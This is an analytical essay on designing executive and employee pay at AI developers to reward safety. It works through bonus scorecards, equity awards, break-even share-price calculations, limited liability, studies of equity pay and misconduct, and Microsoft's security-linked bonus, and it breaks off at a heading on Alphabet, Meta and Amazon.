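# Tying executive and employee pay to safety at AI developers

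## How pay at AI developers works, and why safety is hard to pay for

AI developers, the companies that train and release AI models, pay their senior people much as other technology companies do, with a salary, an annual bonus and shares. Safety-linked pay makes part of that pay depend on how carefully the company builds and releases its models. Oil, mining and banking companies have already used versions of it, and workplace safety is one of the goals in ESG-linked pay, which is executive pay that depends partly on environmental, social or governance goals.

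The argument for tying pay to safety at an AI developer is that the people who decide when a model is ready often gain if the company releases it sooner, and a board can pay them to wait. But a board can only pay for what it can measure, and anyone paid according to a measure has a reason to raise their score, whether or not the models get safer.

### One package, from grant to sale

Salary is a fixed sum, so it doesn't reward care or penalize haste. Fortune (2026) found Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers. Other kinds of pay make up most of the total for people nearer the top. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made $18 million in 2025, most of it in stock and option awards, according to KSL's *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*, a Reuters story of October 2026. His salary doubled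 to $1.4 million in July 2026.

A hypothetical head of product at an AI developer whose shares do not yet trade on a stock exchange has a salary of $500,000. She can also earn an annual bonus, which is pay for one year's results, usually in cash. Her target bonus is 100% of salary, or another $500,000. That is the top of the range in a model prospectus by the law firm Cooley, where the executives of an invented company have targets of 50% to 100% of salary and the board or its compensation committee sets the goals.

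A scorecard is a list of weighted goals used to calculate how much of an award to pay, based on the year's results. Her scorecard puts 50% on revenue, 35% on product launches and 15% on safety. If the company fully meets the first two goals and completely fails the safety goal, she loses $75,000 of her $500,000 award and still collects $425,000. A board that found this too lenient could make safety a gate, a condition the company must meet before any of the award pays out. The same failure would then cost her the whole $500,000.

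She also receives an equity award, whose value follows the company's share price. Such an award may consist of shares, options (rights to buy shares at a set price, usually the price on the day of the grant) or restricted stock units (promises of shares at a later date if certain conditions hold). The board grants her 40,000 restricted stock units when a share is worth $100, so the award is worth $4 million on paper. The units vest, or become hers, in four yearly batches of 10,000, provided she stays. If she resigns just after the first batch vests, she keeps 10,000 shares and loses the other 30,000.

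Stock awards can carry conditions other than staying in the job. In 2026 Anthropic's board promised restricted stock units to Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. KSL reported that some of these depend on their remaining at the company and some on its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. A board could write a safety condition into an award in the same way.

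Suppose the share price has reached $130 when the first batch vests. The head of product now has shares worth $1.3 million, but she can't easily sell them because a private company's shares have no open market. Her first chance may be a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff sell vested shares to investors or to the company. She sells 4,000 shares at $150 and receives $600,000. Anthropic was preparing such a sale in February 2026, at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). A stock-market listing lets staff sell more freely, though sometimes in stages. When Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, staff could sell 10% of their holdings that day, according to Dina's *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026).

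The board's control over the money weakens at each step. It can attach conditions to units that have not vested, but it has much less power over cash from a sale two years ago. Deferral extends the board's control by paying part of an award years after the executive earned it. If something goes wrong in the meantime, the board can use malus, which cancels deferred pay before it goes out. Clawback recovers pay already received, which is harder because the executive may have spent it.

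### Who sets the terms

A US company's board of directors decides how much its executives earn and in what form. No US regulator makes that decision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) treats it as a business matter and regulates only disclosure. The board usually hands the detailed work to a compensation committee, a group of its members. A company listed on Nasdaq must give this committee a written charter, according to JD Supra's *NYSE and Nasdaq Adopt Listing Standards for Compensation Committees and Compensation Advisers*. Under the charter, the committee either determines the pay of the chief executive and other executive officers or recommends it to the board, and the chief executive may not be present while the committee discusses and votes on his or her own pay.

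At least one leading AI developer qualifies for an exemption from the rule requiring an independent compensation committee. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that an exchange may class a business as a "controlled company" if one person or group holds more than half the votes, and that a controlled company need not have such a committee. It can still choose to have one. Anthropic described itself as a controlled company in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its IPO. Its seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, but they do not control the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, generally has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors.

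Shareholders of a public company must be given a vote on executive pay at least once every three years, according to the SEC's *Say-on-Pay and Golden Parachute Votes*. The vote covers the chief executive, the chief financial officer and at least three other most highly paid executives. It does not bind the board, and the company only has to disclose whether, and how, it took the last vote into account. Still, companies that suffer an adverse vote nearly always respond to it, though most win more than 80% support in most years, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Fortune 1000 Say-on-Pay* (2025). At Anthropic, the co-founders' 50.1% would presumably carry an advisory vote on their own pay, so the informative figure would be how the other shareholders voted.

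On November 13, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed cutting the number of executives whose pay a company must disclose from typically five or more to two in most cases, the chief executive and the chief financial officer. This could hide from shareholders the pay of a head of research or a head of product, who may have more influence over a model's release than the chief financial officer does. The SEC also proposed new tables that would make an equity award easier to follow through its life, which would help anyone checking a safety condition. Existing rules remain in force for now. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) estimates that if the SEC adopts the proposal in 2027, most companies would first have to apply it in 2029.

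### The agency problem

Economists call the underlying difficulty the agency problem. The executive makes decisions, the board sees only some of the results, and the executive's pay influences those decisions.

The head of product, for example, decides whether a new model gets another six weeks of testing. If it doesn't, the board will see the launch date, the sales and a summary of the tests that staff ran, but not what the extra testing would have found. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told Time magazine in 2024 that a developer gains commercially from each extra stretch of time on the market with the best model, while longer testing gives its safety researchers more confidence that a launch is safe. He said the two are "at least theoretically in tension".

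Before any of her units vest, each $10 rise in the share price adds $400,000 to the value of her award, while the entire safety goal on her scorecard is worth $75,000. That difference could tilt a close call even if she is neither greedy nor reckless. The imbalance is far larger for founders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, put each co-founder's stake at about 240 million shares. That stake comes to roughly $23 billion at the first-day closing price of just over $97 that Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

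It is harder to show that stakes like these have changed anyone's decisions about safety. The usual example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him five days later under pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and the company's staff. Time noted that the staff held valuable equity. They may have campaigned for Altman's return to protect it, but they could also have done so out of loyalty to him.

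In standard accounts of executive pay, the board wants what is good for shareholders and must get the executive to want it too. With AI safety, shareholders may themselves prefer an early launch. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, argue that where safety and profit conflict, the American norm of maximising shareholder wealth favours profit, although the law leaves safety-minded managers considerable discretion. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Israel called this "a flexibility, not a mandate", and knew of no way for the public to sue to enforce it. So a bonus plan can pass concern for safety from the board to executives only if the board already has that concern.

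### Why profit is easier to reward

Even a board that cares a great deal about safety will find it harder to reward than revenue. Revenue comes in daily and accountants total it every quarter, so the pay committee can see a bad year within the year and adjust the bonus. Disasters are rare, so a committee that wants to know whether this year's executive was more careful than last year's will probably find no disasters in either year, and so nothing to compare.

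Safety failures also surface late. The head of product receives her bonus a few months after the year ends, and her last units vest four years after the grant. If a weakness in a model she released in the first year leads to serious harm in the sixth, she will already have received all of the money and may be working somewhere else.

A developer also may not pay for all the damage it causes. McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe AI safety as "one giant negative externality", an externality being a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction. Time quoted Amodei making a similar point, and his examples included the risks of models acting autonomously and threats to national security. Suppose an accident does $50 billion of harm and the developer bears $5 billion of it, in compensation and lost business. The share price will reflect only the $5 billion, so an executive with a large shareholding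 has some reason to avoid the accident, but only about a tenth as much as society has.

The last difficulty is that luck can hide differences in risk. Suppose a careful developer has a 2% chance of a disaster each year and a careless one has a 4% chance. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that each year's risk is independent of the last. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of five years without a disaster is (1 − p)⁵. That is about 90% for the careful developer (0.98⁵) and about 82% for the careless one (0.96⁵). Although the careless developer's yearly risk is twice as high, both would get through most five-year periods without a disaster.

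A board learns very little from such a record. If it initially thought its executives were equally likely to be careful or careless, five years without a disaster should raise its confidence that they are careful from 50% to about 53%. Reaching 90% would take more than a century without a disaster. A disaster is more informative, but starting from the same even odds, a single disastrous year would only make the executives twice as likely to be careless as careful.

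The same arithmetic limits what a bonus can do. Suppose the board promises an executive $1 million if five years pass without a disaster. The careful executive can expect about $904,000 on average and the careless one about $815,000, so halving the risk is worth about $89,000 to an executive over five years. A launch early enough to add $10 to the share price would be worth more than four times that to the head of product while her units are unvested. Even among careful executives, about one in ten would lose the bonus.

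Profit also depends on luck, such as changes in interest rates or rivals' setbacks. But a company makes thousands of sales and reports its results often, so a committee can compare those results with competitors' and remove some of the effect of luck. It cannot make that comparison for an event that has not happened at any company.

### Outcomes and processes

The figures above all concern safety outcomes, meaning what happened to people or systems because of the company's AI, such as whether an incident occurred. A company can instead base pay on a safety process measure, which records what it did to prevent harm, such as the share of planned tests that staff completed before a release or the share of serious faults that they fixed on time.

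Process measures avoid much of the problem of rarity, delay and luck. A developer may test models and fix faults every week, so the committee has plenty to count by the end of the year, and the results are largely within the executive's control. But these measures have no guaranteed connection to harm. Paying for completed tests makes sense only if the tests find the faults that would hurt people and someone acts on the findings.

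Paying people to improve a measure can make the measure less reliable. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. People look for the easiest way to move the number, which may not improve what the number used to track.

If the head of product earns more when her teams complete more tests, she can raise her pay by ordering better testing or by having them split one long test into five short ones. Tying her pay to outcomes, such as the number of incidents, has a similar problem, at least for the smaller incidents that a company learns about mainly from its own staff. The number can fall because people stop reporting incidents as well as because the models get safer.

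## Working out what existing shareholdings reward

An executive at an AI developer may already own a large stake in the company when the board offers her a safety bonus. If releasing a model early would raise the share price enough, she could lose the whole bonus and still make more money overall. A board should work out how big that rise would have to be before it designs the bonus.

### Comparing a stake with a bonus

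The sum is short. Multiply the number of shares an executive holds by the price to get the value of the stake, then divide the pay that depends on safety by that value:

break-even price rise = safety pay at risk ÷ value of the stake

The hypothetical head of product has 40,000 unvested units worth $4 million and a safety goal worth $75,000, so a 1.9% rise in the share price would make up for losing the safety bonus. If she expects skipping six weeks of tests to raise the price by more than that, she can expect to come out ahead financially by skipping them. This calculation overstates how much the bonus deters her, because it assumes she would certainly lose all of it. In practice she might lose only part, or the committee might never learn what the missing tests would have found.

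At the top of a large developer, a small change in the share price can be worth far more than an executive's salary. Lichtenberg counts 240 million shares for an Anthropic co-founder, which were worth $23.3 billion at the first-day closing price of $97.17 reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). A 1% change in that price changes the value of the holding by $233 million, about 167 times Dario Amodei's $1.4 million salary.

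If the board offered him a safety bonus equal to a year's salary, his break-even rise would be 0.006%, a little over half a cent a share. To match the head of product's 1.9%, the board would have to make about $437 million a year depend on safety, and it is hard to imagine a compensation committee proposing that.

The co-founders have each pledged to give 80% of their stock to philanthropy, though the pledges are not legally binding (Gerut, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*). The fifth that a co-founder would keep is 48 million shares, worth $4.7 billion. A 1% move in the share price would change the value of that stake by $47 million, still 33 times the salary, and the break-even rise would be about three cents a share.

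Even that probably understates how strongly the share price motivates the founders. A founder who wants to pay for medical research also has a reason to want the other 80% to be worth more. The founders don't lose control by giving the stock away, because their 50.1% of the votes comes from a special share with no economic rights.

Ordinary staff can make the same comparison. Cameron cites Hill.com estimates that up to 2,800 Anthropic employees held more than $10 million each after the listing. The table includes one such employee, with a hypothetical safety bonus of $40,000, about a tenth of a staff engineer's salary.

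| Who | Value of stake | Value of a 1% price move | Safety pay at risk | Break-even price rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of product (hypothetical) | $4 million | $40,000 | $75,000 | 1.9% |
| Employee with $10 million in shares | $10 million | $100,000 | $40,000 (invented) | 0.4% |
| Co-founder keeping 20% | $4.7 billion | $47 million | $1.4 million (invented) | 0.03% |
| Co-founder, whole stake | $23.3 billion | $233 million | $1.4 million (invented) | 0.006% |

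A co-founder would not necessarily rush a release to raise the share price by half a cent. People with $23 billion may care very little about another $233 million, and they may care a lot about safety. But a founder too rich to care about a rise in the share price would not care about a bonus of a year's salary either.

### Getting the share count right

A board knows how many shares its executives hold, but outsiders checking the board's work have to rely on filings and press reports. Press reports give conflicting figures for Anthropic.

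Cameron reported that the company's value briefly rose above $2 trillion on the first day of trading and then fell to $1.27 trillion by the close, a drop of more than a third. The share price peaked at $115.10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), and closed only about 16% below that. The two valuations must therefore use different numbers of shares.

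The lower one uses shares that already exist. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026), a blog post based on the second amended prospectus, gives a total of 13.09 billion shares after the offering, worth $1.27 trillion at $97.17 each. That total leaves out 1.77 billion shares that people could buy with options and about 1.07 billion promised as restricted stock units. A "fully diluted" count includes shares of this kind. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) cites a Financial Times figure of $1.49 trillion on that basis, which implies roughly 18 billion shares at $83 each. Lichtenberg's June estimate of 16.9 billion was made before the company sold any shares in the IPO, and it assumed that Amazon would convert its loan notes into shares.

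The disagreement doesn't affect what a founder's shares are worth, but it can mislead anyone who calculates their value from a percentage, so it is safer to multiply the number of shares by the share price. Lichtenberg and Gerut put each co-founder's stake at about 1.4% of the company, which is right for the diluted share count. Multiplying 1.4% by the $1.27 trillion headline figure gives less than $18 billion, which is more than $5 billion too low.

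The count of 240 million also needs some smaller corrections. It includes about 2.2 million options, which a founder has to pay to exercise. Even at a guessed exercise price of $50, that would cost $109 million, less than half a percent of the stake's value. Lichtenberg leaves out another 4.6 million shares that Amodei has put into charitable funds, because Amodei votes them but no longer owns them.

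Anthropic (2026) announced that existing holders were selling 23,648,646 shares in the IPO, and Dina, citing Bloomberg, identifies the sellers as the seven co-founders. The total divides exactly by seven, so they may have sold equal amounts. If so, each sold about 3.4 million shares and received $280 million before tax, equal to 200 years of Amodei's salary. Each also kept nearly 99% of their stake, so the break-even calculations barely change.

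### What the awards depend on

Most of a co-founder's stake consists of shares they already own. A board can write conditions into new awards, but it can't add them to existing shares without the co-founder's agreement.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave Dario and Daniela Amodei about 1.4 million options and 2.4 million restricted stock units each, and another 537,000 units each in July. According to Gerut, the units vest quarterly over several years. The only conditions Gerut and KSL mention are the listing and continued service, neither of which rewards safety. The pay tables cover only the two Amodeis, because Anthropic does not count the other five as executive officers. Gerut infers from matching numbers of options and units that the others received the same awards.

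At the first-day close, the 2026 units were worth about $285 million to each of the Amodeis. If the board had made all of them depend on safety, the break-even rise would have been about 1.2%, compared with 0.006% for the hypothetical bonus. That value is spread over several years, and the board would have needed a safety measure reliable enough to determine awards of that size. But a board that wants safety pay to matter to a founder will have to use equity awards, because no plausible cash bonus would be nearly large enough.

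Elon Musk's awards at SpaceX show that a board can attach unusual conditions to equity. SpaceX has also trained AI models since it took over his developer, xAI. Before its IPO in June 2026, SpaceX gave Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards. Gerut reports that both depend on the company's market value, and that one also requires a human colony on Mars while the other also requires data centres in space. Together the awards could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion.

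Musk doesn't get the SpaceX share award without a Mars colony, however high the share price goes, so a board can't dismiss a safety condition on the ground that share awards only work with financial targets. The Mars condition works like a safety gate that an executive must pass to get paid, but it is much easier to verify. Everyone will know whether people are living on Mars, while a committee can't observe in a comparable way whether a model is safe enough. Another difference is that the SpaceX conditions all reward Musk for building more and building it sooner.

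Sam Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and he reportedly received none when the company restructured in October 2025. The break-even formula therefore puts his stake at zero, so any safety bonus would outweigh it. But he can still have a financial interest in OpenAI's decisions through other companies. He was a large shareholder in Reddit when it signed a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024, so a board doing this exercise should also ask about holdings in suppliers and partners. An executive without shares may also want to beat competitors for reasons unrelated to money, so a lack of equity is not evidence of caution.

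### When paper wealth becomes cash

Most OpenAI staff have found buyers for their shares through tender offers. In October 2025, current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a $500 billion valuation, Bloomberg and CNBC reported. More than 600 people took part, selling an average of up to $11 million each, with a limit of $30 million per person. In August 2026, the company bought back roughly $7 billion of shares. It plans to list in 2027, according to Stan.

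Selling shares reduces what an employee stands to gain or lose from later changes in the share price. Suppose the head of product sells half of her $4 million of shares. A given price rise is now worth half as much to her, so her break-even rise doubles from 1.9% to 3.8%, and the safety bonus has more influence on her decisions. But she also has half as much to lose if a model she approved later wrecks the company. OpenAI's $30 million cap will have left people with very large holdings exposed to both gains and losses, while someone with $20 million in eligible shares could have sold everything.

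What shares reward also depends on when staff can sell them. A private company's share price changes mainly when investors agree a new one, at a funding round or a tender offer, so a good launch in the month before may be worth far more to a seller than the same launch in the month after. A public company's price changes all day, so the temptation to time a launch around a sale is less concentrated on particular dates, though staff can't always sell when they like. Anthropic's 10% limit on first-day sales would have let an employee with $10 million of vested shares sell $1 million's worth that day. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported that the prospectus set later dates for other restricted stock. A sensible committee would put those dates on the same calendar as the planned model releases and check where they fall close together.

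Tender offers also give a board some power that it loses after a listing. A private company usually decides whether a sale happens, who may take part and how much each person may sell. It could keep an executive out of the next sale while an investigation into a release is open. Once the shares trade freely, she can sell them through a broker.

### November 2023 at OpenAI

Altman's dismissal is the one public case in which a leading developer's board came into conflict with its chief executive while a share sale was pending. When OpenAI's directors removed him on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a tender offer that would have valued the company at about $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt. Within three days, more than 700 of some 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to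 leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. He returned, and the tender offer later went ahead.

Staff gave reasons other than money at the time. In their letter, they criticised the directors' competence and handling of the dismissal, and complained that the directors had told the company's leaders that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, discussed the staff's motives on *The TED AI Show* podcast in May 2024. She said some people stood to make a lot of money from the tender offer, but others loved their teams, feared for their jobs or cared about the work, and some were afraid to oppose Altman. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that some staff had felt pressure from colleagues to sign and did not want to work at Microsoft.

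The large number of signatures counts against a purely financial explanation. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size during 2023, so many signers must have been recent hires with few or no vested shares to sell. But even they had unvested equity that would have been worthless if the company had collapsed.

The question of motive may matter less to a board than it seems, because almost nobody at OpenAI had a financial reason to take the directors' side. The executive the board had dismissed held no equity, so a board that counted only executives' stakes would have missed the problem. A board should also count the holdings of the whole staff. EconoTimes valued the shares behind Anthropic's outstanding options and restricted stock units at $232.5 billion at the IPO price, before tax and the cost of exercising the options. That is an average of $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees, though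 individual holdings vary.

### Capped losses

A shareholder can't lose more than the shares are worth. Under limited liability, if a company does more damage than it can pay for, its victims generally can't collect the rest from its shareholders. Once a disaster is bad enough to make the company worthless, one ten times worse would add to the victims' losses but cost the shareholders nothing extra.

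Suppose an early release would raise Anthropic's share price by 5% if all goes well, but has some chance, p, of causing a disaster that destroys the company. A co-founder would gain about $1.2 billion in the first case and lose $23.3 billion in the second. On money alone, and ignoring any dislike of risk, the release is worth it to him as long as (1 − p) × 5% is greater than p × 100%, which is true for any p below about 4.8%, or nearly one in twenty. This threshold is the same whether the disaster does $2 trillion or $50 trillion of harm to other people.

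The size of the stake makes no difference either, because it multiplies the gain and the loss equally. The head of product, with her $4 million, would reach the same 4.8%. A large stake makes a safety bonus look small by comparison, but it doesn't in itself make the owner more willing to gamble.

Options can reward much bigger gambles than shares do. Someone with an option to buy at $90 when the price is $97.17 has $7.17 of profit to lose. A 5% rise in the share price would add $4.86 to that profit, so by the same arithmetic she would accept a 40% chance of destroying the company. (This ignores the extra value an option has because the price may climb further before it expires, which would lower the figure.) The risk comes from new options with an exercise price close to today's share price. Anthropic's outstanding options have an average exercise price of $2.91, according to EconoTimes,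 and at that price the acceptable chance is 4.9%, almost the same as for a share. Awards like Musk's, which pay only if the company's value passes some high milestone, create a similar incentive to gamble, because he gets nothing whether he misses the milestone narrowly or by a lot.

However, an executive whose fortune is in one company's shares has a strong reason to avoid a disaster that would ruin the company. BP lost about half its market value in the two months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion of April 2010. A similar fall would cost an Anthropic co-founder more than $11 billion, a larger penalty than any bonus plan could impose. Most people also dislike risking everything they own, so a real founder would probably refuse a 5% gain that came with a one-in-twenty chance of ruin. The executive would also be among the victims of the very worst disasters.

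Existing shareholdings discourage harm only if the harm lowers the share price while the executive still holds the shares. That did not happen at the chemical company DuPont, which for decades released a toxic compound used in making Teflon and later paid heavily for it. Using documents that came out in litigation, Shapira and Zingales (2017) concluded in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* that the pollution had still been a reasonable bet for shareholders given the odds of getting caught, even though preventing it would have cost less than the damage to people's health. Large shareholdings also did not stop bank executives from taking the risks that led to the 2008 financial crisis.

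### What studies of equity pay found

The two arguments lead to different predictions. If the cap on losses drives behaviour, options should be associated with more wrongdoing than shares are. If the reply is right, ordinary shares should be harmless or even helpful.

Two studies link misreporting of company accounts to executives' stock options. Burns and Kedia (2006), in *The Impact of Performance-Based Compensation on Misreporting*, compared large US companies that had to correct their accounts with others that didn't. Misreporting was more likely when the chief executive's options gained more from a rising share price. They found no such link for restricted stock, other shareholdings, or salary and bonus. They attributed this to options limiting what an executive loses if someone uncovers the misreporting. Armstrong, Larcker, Ormazabal and colleagues (2013), in *The Relation Between Equity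 Incentives and Misreporting*, distinguished what executives gain from a higher share price from what they gain from a more volatile one. Misreporting was associated with the gain from volatility, which comes mainly from options.

Studies that lump shares and options together find much less evidence linking equity to accounting fraud or irregularities. *Is There a Link Between Executive Equity Incentives and Accounting Fraud?* (Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew, 2006) compared 50 companies that the SEC accused of fraud with similar companies and found no consistent link between equity incentives and fraud. *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities* (Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker, 2010) matched chief executives who worked in similar conditions but held different amounts of equity, and found that those with more equity had, if anything, fewer irregularities.

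Product recalls are a closer comparison to AI safety than accounting is, because an executive who misreports profits usually knows it. *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) found that companies that paid their chief executives more in options went on to have more recalls. The link was weaker for founders and long-serving chief executives, which is mildly reassuring about companies still run by their founders. But recalls are an imperfect measure of safety, since a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would keep selling. *Executive Compensation and Environmental Harm* (Minor, 2016) found that pay packages with strong performance incentives raised the odds of a company breaking environmental law by 40% to 60%.

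These studies all compare companies that chose their own pay plans. A company that wants bold decisions may both hire a bold chief executive and pay in options, so the options could appear to cause behaviour that came from the executive's temperament. The studies also count only detected offences. I don't expect them to predict how many dangerous releases a given award would cause.

Every board decides each year what kind of equity to grant. Restricted stock has a better record than options with an exercise price near the current share price, and a board can switch from those options to restricted stock without having to measure safety.

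## What AI developers' bonus plans reward today

Among the large AI developers, Microsoft offers the fullest public example of a safety goal in a bonus plan. Since July 2024, part of its senior leaders' annual bonus has depended on cybersecurity, which covers how well the company protects its own systems and its customers from attackers. Microsoft trains AI models and sells access to OpenAI's, but the goal doesn't cover the wider risks of AI.

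### The breach behind Microsoft's security goal

In 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that US officials linked to China, obtained a signing key that Microsoft's systems used to confirm that logins were genuine. The hackers could then forge logins and read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts under the Department of Homeland Security, investigated and concluded in spring 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the breach and that the company's security culture was inadequate.

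In May 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff in *Prioritizing security above all else* to choose security when it conflicted with another priority, even if that meant holding back new features. He also promised to base part of the senior leadership team's pay on progress towards security milestones. In June, the company's president, Brad Smith, told a congressional committee that one third of each senior leader's individual performance score would depend on security. Microsoft later made security part of every employee's performance review.

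Microsoft disclosed in October 2024 that Satya Nadella had asked for a smaller cash bonus for the year just ended, in recognition of his own responsibility for security. He received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. The cut was much larger than the new goal could have imposed, and it came before that goal had paid out anything. Such a cut doesn't require a formula, but it does require a chief executive willing to ask for it or directors willing to insist on it. An unexpected cut also can't influence the decisions that led to it, although it may make the executive more careful afterwards.

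### How much of the package depends on security

Nadella's bonus already had room for goals other than profit. According to Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2024* (2024), financial goals decided 70% of it and an "operational" assessment in three categories decided the other 30%. For the other top executives the split was 50-50. (A proxy statement is the document that a US company sends its shareholders before they vote at the annual meeting.)

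The compensation committee kept those proportions for the year from July 2024 to June 2025. Microsoft explained in its October 2025 proxy statement that it made room for security by merging two operational categories, one for products and strategy and one for customers and other stakeholders. So the weight given to security came from other non-financial goals, and revenue and profit counted as much as before.

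These are the amounts Nadella would have received for hitting every target exactly, calculated from the weights in that statement:

| Part of Nadella's pay | Target value | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5 million | Fixed |
| Bonus: financial | $5.25 million | Revenue and operating income |
| Bonus: security | $0.75 million | Directors' assessment |
| Bonus: products, customers and stakeholders | $0.75 million | Directors' assessment |
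| Bonus: culture | $0.75 million | Directors' assessment |
| Stock award | $50 million | Revenue growth and shareholder return |

Security accounts for one third of Nadella's individual score, but only a tenth of his bonus and 1.25% of his target pay. Growth in revenue from Xbox games and services determines 15% of his stock award. That 15% is worth $7.5 million at target, ten times as much as the security portion of his bonus.

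The stock award also depends on how Microsoft's shares perform against those of other S&P 500 companies over three years. A ranking in the middle leaves the award unchanged, and a ranking in the top fifth multiplies it by 1.5, which would add $25 million to an award otherwise paying out at target. The security goal can pay at most $1.5 million, because the directors can score each category no higher than 200%.

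Security counts for more in the other executives' bonuses because half of each bonus depends on the operational assessment. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, had a target bonus of $2.5 million. If the committee based a third of the operational half on security, as Smith had described, the security portion was worth about $417,000 to her at target, or a sixth of the bonus. Her target stock awards were worth $19.5 million, and half of them vested over time regardless of performance.

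### The first scores

The directors gave Nadella 140% for security, 160% for products, customers and stakeholders, and 155% for culture. His operational score was the average of the three, 151.67%. Combined with his 117% score for the financial goals, this gave him a cash bonus of $9,555,000, or 127.4% of target.

Security contributed $1.05 million of that bonus. It was his lowest score, so the directors distinguished somewhat between the categories, but raising that score to 160% would have added only $150,000. His total pay for the year was about $96 million, around $84 million of it in stock, according to Windows Central, so a security score of zero would have reduced his pay by roughly 1%.

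The break-even formula gives a similar result. Dividing the $1.05 million by his $50 million target stock award for the year gives 2.1%, close to the hypothetical head of product's 1.9%. This calculation leaves out the shares he already owned.

None of this means that Nadella neglected security. He had other reasons to prevent another breach, including his reputation and the risk of losing government customers. But those reasons existed before 2024, and another $1 million probably added little to his motivation when he was earning $96 million.

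### What an outsider can check

Readers can recalculate the financial part of Microsoft's bonus from the threshold, target and maximum the company published for each goal. Revenue, as the plan defines it, was $289.18 billion, between the threshold of $273.20 billion and the target of $290.64 billion. If the payout rises in a straight line from 50% at the threshold to 100% at the target, the result is 95.81%, the figure Microsoft reported. Operating income beat its target, and a straight line from 100% at the target to 200% at the maximum gives 138.18%, which also matches. The financial score of 117% is the average of the two payouts.

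Nobody can do the same for security. Microsoft named four indicators that the assessment may have included:

- faster automated response to problems
- customer trust
- finding and reducing cybersecurity risks
- a "security mindset culture"

Microsoft gave no target or weight for any of these measures. A score of 140% should mean that Nadella beat expectations, but shareholders don't know what the directors expected.

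In its published reasons for the score, Microsoft credited Nadella with devoting the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to its Secure Future Initiative, a security programme launched in November 2023. That figure measures effort. Microsoft also credited him with starting a European security programme, working with governments on new threats and helping more than 700 rural hospitals in the US. Those may be worthwhile, but a company can help secure a hospital while leaving its own systems exposed. Only one item describes results inside Microsoft, and it mentions "quantifiable progress" without any figures.

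In an April 2025 progress report on the initiative, the company said that five of its 28 objectives were nearly complete and that it had made significant progress on 11 others. These figures measure safety processes and would have been a natural basis for a score, but shareholders can't tell whether the directors used them.

Microsoft discloses even less about the other four executives in the proxy statement, giving each a single operational score with no breakdown. Hood, the head of sales and the president all received 156.67%, while the head of marketing received 140%. If the three categories carried equal weight, Hood's scores added up to 470%. Her security score could then have been as low as 70%, if she received the maximum 200% in the other two categories, or as high as 200%. The three identical totals could be a coincidence, but because the jobs are so different, it seems more likely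 that the committee graded these executives together. That would fit poorly with a plan meant to hold individuals accountable.

Apart from Nadella, the executives in the statement run finance, sales, marketing, and legal and public affairs. The heads of Microsoft's engineering groups have more direct control over the security of its products, but their scores are not public. If the SEC adopts its disclosure proposal, Microsoft could report on only Nadella and Hood.

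The review board that had criticised Microsoft did not return to judge the results either. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, halfway through the security goal's first year.

### What changed in the second year

In July 2025, a few weeks into Microsoft's new financial year, hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, and broke into hundreds of organisations. Microsoft had released a patch earlier that month, but it didn't fully fix the flaws. The attacks fell outside the period covered by the 140% score, although at least some of the flaws already existed during that period. Any penalty would have to come out of the bonus for the new financial year.

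Microsoft reported that year's pay in October 2026. Nadella's total fell by about 6%, from $96.4 million to $90.6 million, according to *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026). Citing The Information, Constantin reported that a 5% fall in Xbox content revenue had reduced Nadella's cash bonus. Under the previous year's plan, Xbox revenue was weighted separately only in the stock award, and it affected the cash bonus only as a small part of total revenue. Either the plan changed or the report conflated the two awards.

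Shareholders can't tell from the fall in Nadella's total pay how the directors judged security. They would need the security score and the reasons for it. If the weights stayed the same, cutting that score from 140% to zero would have cost him $1.05 million. His pay fell by $5.8 million, and the value of a stock award can easily change by more than that for reasons unrelated to security.

### Alphabet, Meta and Amazon

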